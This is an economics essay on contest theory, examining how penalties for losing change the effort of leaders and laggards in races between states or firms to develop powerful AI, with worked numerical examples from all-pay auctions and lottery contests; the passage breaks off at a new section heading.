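# Loser Penalties and Existential Stakes: When Weaker Contestants Do Not Give Up

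## Why weaker contestants are expected to give up

Contest theory, a branch of economics that researchers apply to patents, elections, sport and war, usually predicts that a contestant that is far behind will reduce its effort or quit. Some people find this reassuring when they consider competition between states over artificial intelligence (AI), because a leader whose rival has quit is under less pressure and can spend more time on safety. But the prediction usually comes from models in which the loser gets nothing. A government that fears the leading state will use AI to dominate it expects something worse than nothing if it loses, so it may not give up even when it is far behind.

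### Contests, effort and prizes

A contest is a competition in which each side spends effort it cannot recover, and relative effort decides who wins. Effort means any resource a side puts in, such as researchers' time, computer chips or soldiers. For example, a company that comes second in a patent race does not get its research budget back. *Dynamic Contests* (Konrad, 2010) describes a simple contest in which each contestant's payoff is its chance of winning, multiplied by the value it places on the prize, minus its effort. Two companies can value the same market differently.

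Economists mostly use two rules to turn effort into a chance of winning. In an all-pay auction, the side with the highest effort wins for certain, and a side that falls just short gets nothing for its effort. In a lottery contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, so a side that puts in 10 units of effort against a rival's 30 still wins one time in four. Luck therefore matters much more in a lottery contest, and a real technology race presumably lies somewhere between the two.

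The leader is the contestant that is ahead or stronger, and the laggard is the one that is behind or weaker. When contestants are unequal, the laggard tends to put in less effort, and often the leader does too. Economists call this the discouragement effect. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* gives a plain version of the usual explanation. An extra unit of the laggard's effort does less to improve its chance of winning, so it puts in less. The leader can get the same chance of winning with less effort, so it eases off as well.

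### A prize worth 100 to one side and 40 to the other

Suppose that winning is worth 100 to the leader and 40 to the laggard, and that losing is worth 0 to both. In an all-pay auction, each side has to choose its effort unpredictably. If the laggard always chose an effort of 10, the leader would choose 11, and the laggard would then do better with 12 or nothing. Arye Hillman and John Riley published the solution in 1989, and Konrad and Kovenock (2006) restate it in *Multi-battle contests*. The leader picks an effort at random between 0 and 40, with every level equally likely. The laggard makes no effort 60 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random from the same range.

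The leader can guarantee itself a payoff of 60. The prize is worth 100 to the leader but only 40 to the laggard, who will never put in more than 40 of effort, so the leader can win for certain by putting in 40. It is willing to try lower efforts only if they also bring in 60 on average. An effort barely above zero does that only if the laggard makes no effort 60 percent of the time, since the leader then wins the 100 in six cases out of ten.

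The laggard's expected payoff is zero whatever it does. For example, if it spends 20, it beats the leader half the time, so its expected winnings are half of 40, which equals the 20 it spent. It enters 40 percent of the time and wins half of those contests, so it wins 20 percent overall.

Under the lottery rule, the weaker contestant reduces its effort but never drops out. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) gives a formula in which a side's effort equals the square of its own prize value, multiplied by the rival's value and divided by the square of the two values' sum. The table compares both contests with one between equals who each value the prize at 100.

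| | All-pay auction, 100 against 100 | All-pay auction, 100 against 40 | Lottery contest, 100 against 100 | Lottery contest, 100 against 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's average effort | 50 | 20 | 25 | 20.4 |
| Laggard's average effort | 50 | 8 | 25 | 8.2 |
| How often the laggard stays out | never | 60% | never | never |
| Laggard's chance of winning | 50% | 20% | 50% | 29% |
| Leader's expected payoff | 0 | 60 | 25 | 51 |
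| Laggard's expected payoff | 0 | 0 | 25 | 3.3 |

The average efforts in the two unequal contests are nearly the same, but the laggard reaches its average of about 8 differently in each. In the all-pay auction it quits more often than not, while in the lottery contest it always competes at a low level. "Giving up" can mean either, and the difference matters to a leader deciding whether to relax.

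The figure of 40 can also describe a laggard that wants the prize as much as the leader does but has a higher cost of effort. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) counts a contestant as weak if it has either a lower value of winning or a higher cost per unit of effort, and in the simple models the two are equivalent. Suppose a laggard values winning at 100 but each unit of progress costs it 2.5 times as much as it costs the leader. Dividing the laggard's whole payoff by 2.5 gives a prize of 40 and a cost of 1 per unit. In the lottery contest, this laggard makes 8.2 units of progress and spends 20.4 on them, exactly what the leader spends, so comparing their budgets alone would not show that either side was behind.

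### Falling behind during a race

In the example, the two sides are unequal from the start. Contestants who start out equal can also become unequal during a race, which is closer to what people mean by a lead in AI.

Konrad uses the example of a tennis match in which the first player to win three sets wins. Suppose both players value winning the match at 100, and one needs one more set while the other needs two. If the trailing player wins the next set, the players are level with one set to go. If each set works as an all-pay auction, the effort two equal players put into that last set would use up the full value of the prize, as in the first column of the table, so reaching it is worth nothing to either player. The trailing player therefore has nothing to gain from winning the next set and does not try.

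The result is milder with lottery contests. Reaching a tied score is now worth 25 to each player. The leader gets 100 by winning the next set and 25 by losing it, a difference of 75, while the laggard gets 25 by winning and nothing by losing. Both players want the match equally, so the score alone makes the next set worth three times as much to the leader. Konrad concludes that competition tends to slacken once one side is far enough ahead.

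Konrad and Kovenock note that in many models of research races, the side that is behind gives up. They found that this changes if each stage carries its own prize. A firm that wins an early stage may, for instance, cut its costs in another line of production. With such prizes, the laggard keeps spending even when far behind, and it has a considerable probability of catching up. An AI company that earns revenue from each model it releases looks more like a contestant in a race with stage prizes.

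### An effect with many exceptions

In a 2025 journal article, Drugov and Ryvkin conclude that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical foundation, although economists often cite it as if it were a general law and use it to argue for levelling the field between contestants. They examined the common models of one-off contests except the all-pay auction, so their results concern lottery contests and similar models in which each side settles on a definite effort.

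Whether inequality appears to lower total effort depends partly on which equal contest is used for comparison. In the lottery contest where the contestants value the prize at 100 and 40, total effort is 28.6. If both valued it at 70, the average, total effort would be 35, so inequality seems to have lowered it. If both valued it at 50, total effort would be 25, and by that comparison inequality has raised it. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that for models of this type there is nearly always one way of increasing inequality that lowers total effort and another that raises it.

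They also give a case in which the choice of benchmark does not matter. Two players compete for a prize of 1, chance adds to or subtracts from each one's output, and a player's ability multiplies its own effort and shrinks the rival's. If the stronger player is better by a ratio *r*, it exerts effort *r* and the weaker one exerts 1/*r*, so total effort is lowest, at 2, when the players are equal. This is a valid counterexample, but the effect is small. The formula applies only while the weaker player has some chance of winning, which rules out any *r* above about 1.13, and within that range total effort rises by less than 1 percent.

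In that example, the weaker player cuts its effort, as in the standard account, but the stronger player works harder. Drugov and Ryvkin show that in a whole class of models, when the players differ only slightly, one side's effort normally rises by about as much as the other's falls. Among widely used models, they found only one in which both sides ease off together as the textbooks describe, counting disguised versions of it as the same model. This result is more useful for the AI question because it shows that the leader may not slow down when a laggard does.

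Evidence from sport is mixed too. Drugov and Ryvkin cite studies which found that when a star takes part, other competitors do worse in golf and chess but better in sprinting and swimming.

### From a large lead to a safe one

The hope that a large lead would calm an AI race comes from a worry that competition makes firms less careful about safety. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race in which firms can raise their chance of winning by taking less care. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model, each firm that cuts safety pushes the others to do the same, causing a race to the bottom. If rivalry makes firms rush, a leader without serious rivals should be able to slow down.

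*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies as rivals for commercial leadership who share the risk of a catastrophe. In an illustrative calculation, the most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months when three companies race and 69 months under a common rule on research. Catastrophe is more likely under racing than under the rule. The contest for leadership accounts for 65 percent of that difference when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and for 44 percent when it is 25 percent. The model is stylised, but if a large lead really did end the contest, the gain in safety would be considerable.

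A model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) can be used to estimate how much a leader gains by racing. Two countries each either pause or race. Racing lowers a country's safety from 1 to 0.85 and improves its chances as much as an extra 0.15 of lead would. The value of a lead depends on how uncertain the technology is, and this example sets that uncertainty at 0.15 for illustration. If the countries are level and both pause, each wins half the time. A country that raced while the other paused would win 73 percent of the time, so each has a strong incentive to race. If one country instead has a lead of 0.45, it wins 95 percent of the time when both pause. Racing would raise that only to 98 percent, for the same loss of safety.

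The laggard's behaviour still matters to this leader, because the leader's chance of winning drops from 95 to 88 percent if it pauses while the laggard races. The discouragement effect is supposed to remove that danger, since a laggard with so little hope of winning should not bother to race. The argument therefore holds only if the lead is large enough, which depends heavily on the model, and if the laggard responds to long odds by easing off.

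### What the loser is left with

The second of these assumes that losing is no worse than staying out. In the 100-against-40 example, both have a payoff of zero. Models of AI races often keep the payoff from losing at zero or above too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets something between 0 and 1. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two rivals must each decide when to deploy a human-level AI system, and the follower's share of the market is close to zero. That model does include an outcome far worse than zero, a global catastrophe, but the cause is a badly aligned system rather than coming second. If the rival's system works safely, the follower loses only its share of the prize.

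In many contests, it is reasonable to assume that the loser loses only what it spent competing. A company that fails to win a patent, for example, has wasted its research budget but carries on. In other contests, the assumption is plainly wrong. The first example in Konrad's own essay is the struggle for power among kings and dictators, and he notes that a ruler who loses power often loses his life too.

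The loser penalty, written *L*, is how far defeat lowers a contestant's payoff below zero, not counting the effort it has spent. If *V* is the value of the prize, the difference between winning and losing is *V* + *L*, which is called the stake or, among economists, the effective valuation. A government that would gain 40 from leading in AI, and would lose 30 if a rival led instead, has a stake of 70. An analyst who counted only the 40 would take it for a weaker contestant than it is. Drugov and Ryvkin mention in a footnote the economist Alan Gelder's model of a drawn-out contest, in which a penalty for losing can lead the side that is behind to make a last stand.

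## How a penalty for losing changes the effort of both sides

In the simple models, a government that would gain 40 from leading in AI and lose 30 if a rival led competes just as hard as one that would gain 70 from leading and lose nothing if a rival led. This holds when the penalty is unavoidable, meaning that the loser suffers the penalty even if it never competed.

### Why the penalty adds to the prize

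Let *p* be a contestant's chance of winning. It gets *V* if it wins and −*L* if it loses, and it pays for its effort in both cases. Its expected payoff is

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − effort = −*L* + *p*(*V* + *L*) − effort.

The −*L* at the front is the same at every level of effort, so it doesn't affect how much effort the contestant makes. The rest is the payoff from competing for a prize of *V* + *L*. The penalty is therefore equivalent to taking *L* from the contestant at the start and adding it to the prize.

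Suppose the government in the example has an even chance of winning after exerting an effort of 10. If it competes, its expected payoff is −30 + 35 − 10, or −5. If it concedes, it gets −30. Competing therefore leaves it 25 better off than conceding, even though its expected payoff is negative. Without the penalty, competing would leave it only 10 better off.

Economists have known for some time that for any contest with punishments, there is one with only rewards that gives the same incentives. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2010), in *Carrots and Sticks*, say this is why research on contests concentrated on rewards. The two contests produce the same effort, but the contestants are worse off in the one with punishments.

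Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, solve a lottery contest between two equal players in which the payoff from losing can be any number below the payoff from winning. Each player's effort is a quarter of the difference between the two payoffs. If winning brings 100 and losing brings −60, each player makes an effort of 40 and has an expected net payoff of −20.

Their model also covers contests in which the loser suffers more the harder the winner has worked, which they note is common in military conflict. Suppose that winning is worth 100 and that the loser loses 1 for every unit of the winner's effort. Each side then exerts 33.3 units of effort, compared with 25 in the ordinary contest, and each side's expected payoff falls to zero.

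These models assume that the prize, the penalty and the effort can be measured on a single scale, and that contestants care only about average payoffs. The loss of national independence is hard to measure on the same scale as spending on computer chips. The models also leave out limits on how much a contestant can spend.

### Both equilibria in full

S1 is the larger stake and S2 the smaller. The all-pay auction has the same kind of solution as with prize values of 100 and 40, but with stakes replacing those values.

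The side with the larger stake, S1, picks its effort at random between 0 and the smaller stake, S2, so its average effort is S2/2. The side with the smaller stake stays out with probability 1 − S2/S1 and otherwise picks from the same range. Overall, its average effort is S2²/(2·S1) and its chance of winning is S2/(2·S1).

Before penalties, the side with the larger stake has an expected payoff of S1 − S2 and the other side has zero. Each side's final payoff is this amount minus its own penalty.

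In the lottery contest, each side adds effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by one. With efforts *x*1 and *x*2, an extra unit from one side raises its chance of winning by the rival's effort divided by (*x*1 + *x*2)². When both sides stop adding effort, S1·*x*2 = S2·*x*1 = (*x*1 + *x*2)², where S1 and S2 are their stakes. Each side's effort is therefore proportional to its stake, and its chance of winning is its share of the combined stakes. Side *i*, facing rival *j*, exerts effort S*i*²·S*j*/(S1 + S2)², and its payoff is S*i*³/(S1 + S2)² minus its own penalty. Total effort is S1·S2/(S1 + S2).

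### Four cases

The tables add penalties for losing to the earlier example, in which the leader values winning at 100 and the laggard values it at 40. The figures are the author's own calculations from the formulas above, using illustrative numbers. "Leader" and "laggard" keep their original meaning even where the laggard ends up with the larger stake.

All-pay auction:

| Penalty for losing | Stakes (leader, laggard) | Leader's average effort | Laggard's average effort | Total effort | Laggard's chance of winning | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
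|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 40 | 20 | 8 | 28 | 20% | 60 | 0 |
| 60 on the laggard | 100, 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% | 0 | −60 |
| 60 on both | 160, 100 | 50 | 31.25 | 81.25 | 31% | 0 | −60 |
| 110 on the laggard | 100, 150 | 33.3 | 50 | 83.3 | 67% | 0 | −60 |

Lottery contest:

| Penalty for losing | Stakes (leader, laggard) | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort | Laggard's chance of winning | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
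|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 40 | 20.4 | 8.2 | 28.6 | 29% | 51 | 3.3 |
| 60 on the laggard | 100, 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 | −35 |
| 60 on both | 160, 100 | 37.9 | 23.7 | 61.5 | 38% | 0.6 | −45 |
| 110 on the laggard | 100, 150 | 24 | 36 | 60 | 60% | 16 | −56 |

A penalty of 60 on the laggard alone cancels the discouragement effect. Without the penalty, the laggard stayed out of the all-pay auction 60 percent of the time, but now it always takes part. The leader's stakes are unchanged, but its average effort rises from 20 to 50 because the laggard may now put in anything up to 100.

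The stakes are equal here because the penalty of 60 equals the difference in what winning is worth to the two sides. A larger penalty reverses the roles. With a penalty of 110 for the laggard, the leader stays out of the all-pay auction a third of the time. This assumes that the leader's only advantage is that it values the prize more. If it can also make the same progress with less effort, it takes a larger penalty to make the two sides even.

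In the all-pay auction, total effort is lower when the laggard's penalty is 110 than when it is 60. The side with the larger stake makes an average effort of half its rival's stake. The leader's stake doesn't change, so the laggard's average effort stays at 50. The leader, now the weaker side, cuts its effort from 50 to 33.3. Raising the laggard's penalty therefore increases total effort in this contest only until the two sides' stakes are equal. In the lottery contest, the same increase in the penalty still raises total effort, from 50 to 60, though the leader's effort falls slightly.

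### When the leader is afraid as well

If only the leader faces the penalty of 60, the stakes are 160 for the leader and 40 for the laggard. In the lottery contest, the leader's effort then rises from 20.4 to 25.6 and the laggard's falls from 8.2 to 6.4. This fits a general result in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti, 1999) that both sides work harder when the underdog's valuation of winning rises, but the underdog works less when the favourite's rises. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013), a review, credits an earlier paper by Stein with the finding that both sides' efforts rise with the highest valuation. The two-player formula contradicts this for the laggard, whose effort falls.

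In the all-pay auction, the leader's average effort stays at 20 while the laggard's falls from 8 to 5, and the laggard now stays out three-quarters of the time. So the contest becomes more lopsided when the leader comes to fear losing its position and the laggard has no such fear. A laggard's fear makes it more even, at least until the stakes are level.

If both sides face the same penalty, their stakes still differ by 60, but that difference is a smaller share of the total at stake for each. The laggard's stake is 40 percent of the leader's without a penalty and 62.5 percent with a penalty of 60 on each side. With a penalty of 500 on each, the stakes would be 600 and 540, a ratio of 90 percent. The laggard would then stay out of the all-pay auction only one time in ten, and average effort would be 270 for the leader and 243 for the laggard. If two governments both see defeat as a catastrophe,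 it hardly matters that one values victory more.

### Who pays for the extra effort

The laggard works harder when it faces a penalty, but it does not end up better off than without one. In the all-pay auction, a laggard with a penalty of 60 has an expected payoff of −60, the same as if it had conceded at once, because the chance of winning it gains is worth exactly as much as the effort it spends.

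The laggard does better in the lottery contest. When only the laggard faces a penalty of 60, it gets a payoff of −35 from competing and −60 from conceding, so it has good reason to compete. It is still about 38 worse off than without the penalty.

A penalty on the laggard also hurts the leader, even when the leader faces no penalty itself. A penalty of 60 on the laggard lowers the leader's expected payoff from 60 to 0 in the all-pay auction and from 51 to 25 in the lottery contest. In the all-pay auction, the leader can guarantee a win by putting in effort equal to the laggard's whole stake, so each unit added to the laggard's penalty raises the effort needed to guarantee a win by one unit.

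In the all-pay auction, the leader's own penalty does not affect its payoff as long as it has the larger stake, because it can guarantee victory with enough effort. Its payoff is the difference between the two prize values minus the laggard's penalty, which comes to 0 whether or not the leader also faces a penalty. In the lottery contest, no amount of effort guarantees victory, and adding a penalty of 60 for the leader lowers its payoff from 25 to 0.6. In both contests, the leader has a selfish reason to make defeat less frightening for the laggard, if the laggard will believe the reassurance.

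### The size of the stakes and their inequality

A penalty for losing raises the total stakes and also changes how equal they are. *On asymmetry in all-pay auctions* (Yoon, 2017) separates these two effects. If *a* is the sum of the stakes and *r* is the smaller stake divided by the larger, total effort in the all-pay auction is *ar*/2, so effort rises with the sum of the stakes and falls as they become more unequal.

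Yoon measures inequality while holding the sum fixed, which avoids the problem Drugov and Ryvkin raised about which equal contest to use for comparison. This is only one possible benchmark, but it is convenient for a penalty, which always raises the sum.

Without a penalty, the sum is 140, the ratio is 0.4, and total effort is 28. A penalty of 60 on the laggard raises the sum to 200, the ratio to 1, and total effort to 100. Most of this increase comes from making the two sides equal, because a sum of 200 with a ratio of 0.4 would produce a total effort of only 40. A penalty of 60 on both sides raises the sum to 260 but the ratio to only 0.625, so total effort is lower, at 81.25.

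The formula for the lottery contest can take the same form, as *a* multiplied by *r*/(1 + *r*)², but inequality matters much less there. For a given sum of stakes, moving from equal stakes to a ratio of 0.4 lowers total effort by 18 percent in the lottery contest and by 60 percent in the all-pay auction. This is why total effort in the lottery table is highest when both sides face the penalty, while in the all-pay auction table it is highest when the penalty makes the two sides equal. If luck plays a large part in who gets to powerful AI first, the size of the stakes should matter more than how evenly they are spread.

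### When rivals do not know each other's stakes

The analysis so far assumes that each side knows exactly what the other stands to gain and lose, but governments rarely know this. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, argues that this assumption is crucial to the standard result for all-pay auctions that total effort falls as one side comes to value the prize more.

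Yoon works through a version in which each side knows its own stake but knows only the range of the other's. Every value between zero and some maximum is equally likely. If the maximum stakes are the figures in the tables, Yoon's formula gives these totals for the all-pay auction, again as the author's own arithmetic:

| Maximum stakes (leader, laggard) | Total effort if each knows the other's stake | Total effort if stakes are private |
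|---|---|---|
| 100, 40 | 28 | 18.3 |
| 100, 100 | 100 | 33.3 |
| 160, 100 | 81.25 | 40.5 |
| 100, 150 | 83.3 | 39.6 |
| 160, 40 | 25 | 19.6 |

In the middle column, each side's stake is known and equals the figure shown. Stakes in the last column are on average only half as large, so the cases are best compared within each column. Higher stakes for the laggard still raise total effort a great deal, but the cases now rank in the same order as in the lottery contest, with effort highest when both sides' stakes go up.

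When rivals are unsure of each other's stakes, raising the stakes for the leader alone slightly increases total effort, as the last row shows, whereas before it reduced total effort. A further increase reduces total effort only once the stronger side's maximum is about 13 times the weaker side's. The claim that fear makes a contest more intense therefore still holds under this uncertainty, but the claim that a leader's fear makes it less intense is much less robust.

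### Penalties with three or more contestants

Penalizing everyone except the winner is the same as penalizing whoever comes last when there are only two contestants, but with three or more, the two penalties differ and lead to different levels of effort.

Moldovanu and colleagues consider an organiser, such as a firm deciding whether to promote its best worker or fire its worst. The organiser has a fixed budget and wants as much total effort as possible. Contestants know their own ability but not each other's, and none of them can leave. If the organiser can use only rewards, it should give everything to the top performer. If it can also use punishments, and they cost the same as rewards, the best choice depends on how ability is distributed.

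When able contestants are more common than weak ones, the organiser should spend the whole budget on punishing whoever comes last. Even a very able contestant then has to work hard to avoid last place, because their rivals are probably able too. When weak contestants are more common, rewarding the winner usually works better, since an able contestant can count on somebody else coming last. If every level of ability is equally likely, the two approaches work equally well.

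The formulas in *Carrots and Sticks* show how much the effects of punishment and reward depend on the distribution of ability. Suppose three contestants have abilities between 0 and 1. If the probability that a contestant's ability is below *x* is *x*², able contestants are common, and each unit of punishment for the last contestant produces 0.91 units of total effort, compared with 0.69 for each unit of reward for the first. If the probability is the square root of *x*, weak contestants are common, and a unit of punishment produces 0.2 units of effort, compared with 0.3 for a unit of reward.

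Punishing more contestants does not always help either. Moldovanu and colleagues find that when punishments are all the same size and cost the organiser nothing, the organiser should punish fewer than half of the contestants if able ones are common, and more than half if weak ones are common. If it punishes nearly everyone, able contestants become discouraged because they may be punished however hard they work.

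Punishment works even better when contestants are equal and know each other's abilities. In *Punishment versus Reward in All-pay Contests with Perfect Information*, Lepore, Mackey and Mackey (2012) find that it then produces more effort than a reward of equal cost in all-pay contests. With three equal contestants, a prize of 60 for first place produces a total effort of 60, while a penalty of 60 for last place produces 120. Escaping the penalty is like winning one of two prizes of 60, and the contestants' total effort equals the combined value of both.

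Sela (2020), in *Optimal allocations of prizes and punishments in Tullock contests*, reaches a similar conclusion for the family of contests that includes the lottery contest. If the players are equal and cannot leave, and prizes and punishments cost the same, the organiser gets the most effort by spending its whole budget on one punishment. If players can leave, it should use one prize and one smaller punishment. An earlier working paper, Sela (2016), *The Optimal Allocation of Punishments in Tullock Contests*, compares giving prizes to a certain number of players with giving punishments of the same size to the same number. Punishments bring more effort if that number is at most half of the players, and prizes do otherwise.

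According to *Prize and Punishment*, an organiser that could punish without limit would have no best scheme, because a harsher punishment would always bring total effort closer to the highest possible level. If there is a maximum punishment, the best scheme is to charge every contestant an entry fee equal to that maximum and give the winner all the fees along with the prize. This is a version of the pot described earlier, except that the winner takes everyone's money instead of only getting its own back.

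The advice to organisers does not carry over directly to an AI race, because nobody sets the penalty for losing one to maximise effort. But it still matters whether the penalty falls on everyone except the winner or only on whoever comes last. Suppose three equally matched states each believe that the first to build powerful AI will dominate the other two and leave each of them worse off by 60. Leaving aside any prize for winning, the penalty then works like a prize of 60 for coming first, and total effort in the all-pay auction is 60. Now suppose the second state to build it could protect itself, so that only the third would be dominated. Fewer states would suffer, but total effort would double to 120, because there would be two safe places to compete for.

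## Penalties that staying out avoids, and penalties it does not

People call an AI race high-stakes in two different situations. A state may fear that whoever leads in AI will dominate every other state, including those that never competed. Or it may fear that the leader will punish it, with sanctions or an attack, for trying and failing to catch up. Staying out protects a state from the punishment but not from the domination. A penalty adds to the prize, as in the earlier examples, only if it also falls on those who stay out. If a state can avoid the penalty by staying out, it may give up sooner.

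### A penalty of 5 is enough

Suppose that in the lottery contest where winning is worth 100 to the leader and 40 to the laggard, the laggard loses 5 if it competes and fails but nothing if it stays out. The calculations in this section are the author's own unless attributed to a named paper.

If the laggard enters, its stake is 45, and its expected payoff under the lottery contest formula is 45 × (45/145)² = 4.3 before subtracting the penalty of 5. The result is negative, so the laggard does better by staying out. Any avoidable penalty above about 4.1 has this effect, because competing without a penalty was worth only 3.3 to the laggard. If the penalty of 5 were unavoidable, the laggard would compete, and its effort would rise from 8.2 to 9.6.

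A state can face both kinds of penalty at once. Suppose the laggard loses 60 whenever the leader wins, and loses a further amount if it competed. That further amount must exceed about 62 to keep the laggard out, compared with 4 without the loss of 60. So a leader whose rivals already expect to be dominated needs a threat about fifteen times as large to deter them from racing.

### When the leader cannot see who has entered

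These figures are for the case where the leader sees whether the laggard is competing before choosing its own effort. If the laggard stays out, the leader can win with almost no effort. A leader that cannot tell whether the laggard is competing has to keep working, because the laggard would enter if it expected the leader to relax.

In the lottery contest with an avoidable penalty of 5, the leader makes an effort of 20, and the laggard enters nine times in ten with an effort of 10. The laggard wins a third of the contests it enters. A third of its stake of 45 is 15, which equals its effort of 10 plus the penalty of 5.

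More surprisingly, the avoidable penalty leaves the laggard's average effort unchanged at 8 in the all-pay auction. The laggard's reach, the highest effort it would find worthwhile, is still 40, because a certain win brings 40 and no penalty. The leader can still guarantee itself 60 by putting in 40. Lower efforts are also worth 60 to the leader only if the laggard behaves exactly as it did without the penalty.

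It is the leader whose effort changes. The laggard must break even at every effort *x* it might choose, or it would not choose it. If *P* is the penalty and *G*(*x*) is the chance that the leader's effort is below *x*, then

(40 + *P*)·*G*(*x*) − *P* − *x* = 0, so *G*(*x*) = (*P* + *x*)/(40 + *P*).

The leader therefore makes no effort with probability *P*/(40 + *P*), and its average effort is 800/(40 + *P*). The table gives the results for both contests when entry is hidden and only the laggard faces a penalty.

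| Contest and penalty | Laggard stays out | Laggard's average effort | Leader's average effort | Laggard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, none | never | 8.2 | 20.4 | 29% |
| Lottery, avoidable 5 | 10% | 9 | 20 | 30% |
| Lottery, avoidable 60 | 71% | 5.1 | 5.1 | 23% |
| Lottery, unavoidable 60 | never | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| All-pay, none | 60% | 8 | 20 | 20% |
| All-pay, avoidable 5 | 60% | 8 | 17.8 | 22% |
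| All-pay, avoidable 60 | 60% | 8 | 8 | 32% |
| All-pay, unavoidable 60 | never | 50 | 50 | 50% |

In the all-pay auction, an avoidable penalty raises the laggard's chance of winning, even though it should deter the laggard, because the leader relies on the penalty and reduces its own effort. I don't expect governments to randomise this precisely, but the two kinds of penalty have very different effects in both contests. An unavoidable penalty of 60 raises total effort to 50 in the lottery contest and 100 in the all-pay auction, while an avoidable one lowers it to about 10 and 16.

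Whether entry is secret also matters more here than the rule for choosing the winner. If the leader can see who has entered, any avoidable penalty keeps the laggard out of the all-pay auction too, because competing there is worth nothing to the laggard even without the penalty.

### Punishing the last in a field that can leave

Earlier work in favour of punishing whoever comes last mostly assumed that nobody could stay out. Thomas and Wang (2013), in *Optimal Punishment in Contests with Endogenous Entry*, drop that assumption. In their model, at least three potential contestants each know their own cost of effort but not the others'. The contestant who exerts the highest effort wins a prize, the entrant who exerts the lowest is punished, and anyone who stays out gets zero.

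The weakest contestant that enters makes no effort. It loses to anyone else who enters, so it enters only because it might be alone, in which case it gets both the prize and the punishment. Thomas and Wang use this to derive the share of contestants that stay out. With three potential contestants, the share is the square root of the ratio of the punishment to the prize. A punishment worth 1 percent of the prize therefore keeps out 10 percent of contestants, one worth 25 percent keeps out half, and one equal to the prize keeps out everyone.

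A small punishment makes the weakest contestants drop out. Those in the middle try less because they face fewer opponents they could beat, and only the strongest try harder. If the punishment is large enough, so many contestants drop out that even the strongest try less.

The punishment that maximises total effort is zero whenever weak contestants are at least as common as able ones, and sometimes even when they are rarer. In one example with many able contestants, it is positive but only about 1.1 percent of the prize. Moldovanu and colleagues had found that some punishment always helps, even when contestants can stay out. Thomas and Wang attribute the difference to that model's assumption that some contestants have almost no chance of winning, so the organiser loses very little effort when they stay out.

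Punishment does better if the organiser cares only about the highest effort. Some punishment is then worthwhile whenever there are enough potential contestants. The highest effort may be the more relevant measure for a technology race, where whoever tries hardest sets the pace. Threatening to punish failed challengers could reduce the number of entrants and still make the leader move faster.

Thomas and Wang add that if staying out also harms contestants, an organiser could introduce some punishment without driving any of them away. The same effect made the laggard above so hard to deter once it feared domination. Contestants' own aversion to losses may also act as a penalty. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026) finds that people who feel losses strongly enough may stay out when doing so gives them a payoff of zero.

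### When the harm depends on who wins

With three or more contestants, a loser may care a great deal about which rival wins. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) starts from the case of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared they would spread to other countries.

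In their model, a seller has one object and several possible buyers. If one buyer gets it, each of the others suffers a harm that depends on who bought it and who is suffering. Refusing to deal with the seller does not protect a buyer from this harm. Economists call what a buyer gets by walking away its outside option, and they usually treat it as a fixed number. Here it is endogenous, meaning that the model determines it, because it depends on what the seller and the remaining buyers do next.

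The seller can exploit this by announcing that if any one buyer refuses to take part, it will sell to the buyer the refuser fears most. To prevent that sale, each buyer will then pay as much as the sale would harm it. Suppose a country values a weapon at 30, and each of two great powers would suffer a loss of 50 if that country got it. Selling the weapon brings the seller at most 30, while keeping it and charging each great power 50 brings in 100. Jehiel and colleagues show that a seller does best by not selling if every possible sale would harm the other buyers more than it would benefit the buyer.

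In another example, with private information, two buyers' values and the harms they would impose lie between 0 and 1. Every buyer pays at least 3/8, even one with no chance of getting the object. The seller expects to collect about 1.11, which is more than the object could be worth to either buyer.

The paper acknowledges that the scheme relies on the seller carrying out its threats even when it would rather not. Nobody is selling leadership in AI, so the extortion does not apply to an AI race. The point about outside options still applies, because how a state can expect to fare if it stays out depends on who races without it.

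### Staying out without being safe

If staying out gives no protection, it might seem that a threatened party should always take part. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic Nonparticipation*, show that this is wrong. They study an auction in which the highest bidder wins and only the winner pays. The numbers here are illustrative but satisfy their conditions. Three firms value a patent equally, and each loses something if a rival gets it:

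| Winner | Firm A's loss | Firm B's loss | Firm C's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | – | 3 | 8 |
| Firm B | 1 | – | 4 |
| Firm C | 10 | 2 | – |

If all three bid, A wins because it would pay up to 10 more than the patent's value to stop C, while C would pay only up to 8 more to stop A. C then loses 8. If C commits to staying out, A no longer has its main reason for bidding, which was to stop C. A would lose just 1 if B won, and B would lose more than that if A won, so B outbids A and C loses only 4.

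With other harms, the likely winner should stay out. If it competes, it wins only by paying a huge price to stop a dangerous rival, which bids high only because it fears the likely winner. If the likely winner stays out, a third firm may get the patent and do less damage than the rival would.

Jehiel and Moldovanu use this to explain a takeover battle over the mineral water company Perrier. The French food group BSN had fought Italy's Agnelli group for control, then proposed handing Perrier to Nestlé, its own powerful rival. In their interpretation, BSN expected to lose and feared the Agnellis more than it feared Nestlé. BSN made its withdrawal credible by selling its Perrier shares to Nestlé.

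The result depends on that commitment. Turning up and bidding zero would not help C, because A would still have to guard against a higher bid. A state that wanted to calm a rival by leaving an AI race would face the same difficulty. It could halt its programme but might struggle to prove that it would not restart.

### When everyone pays

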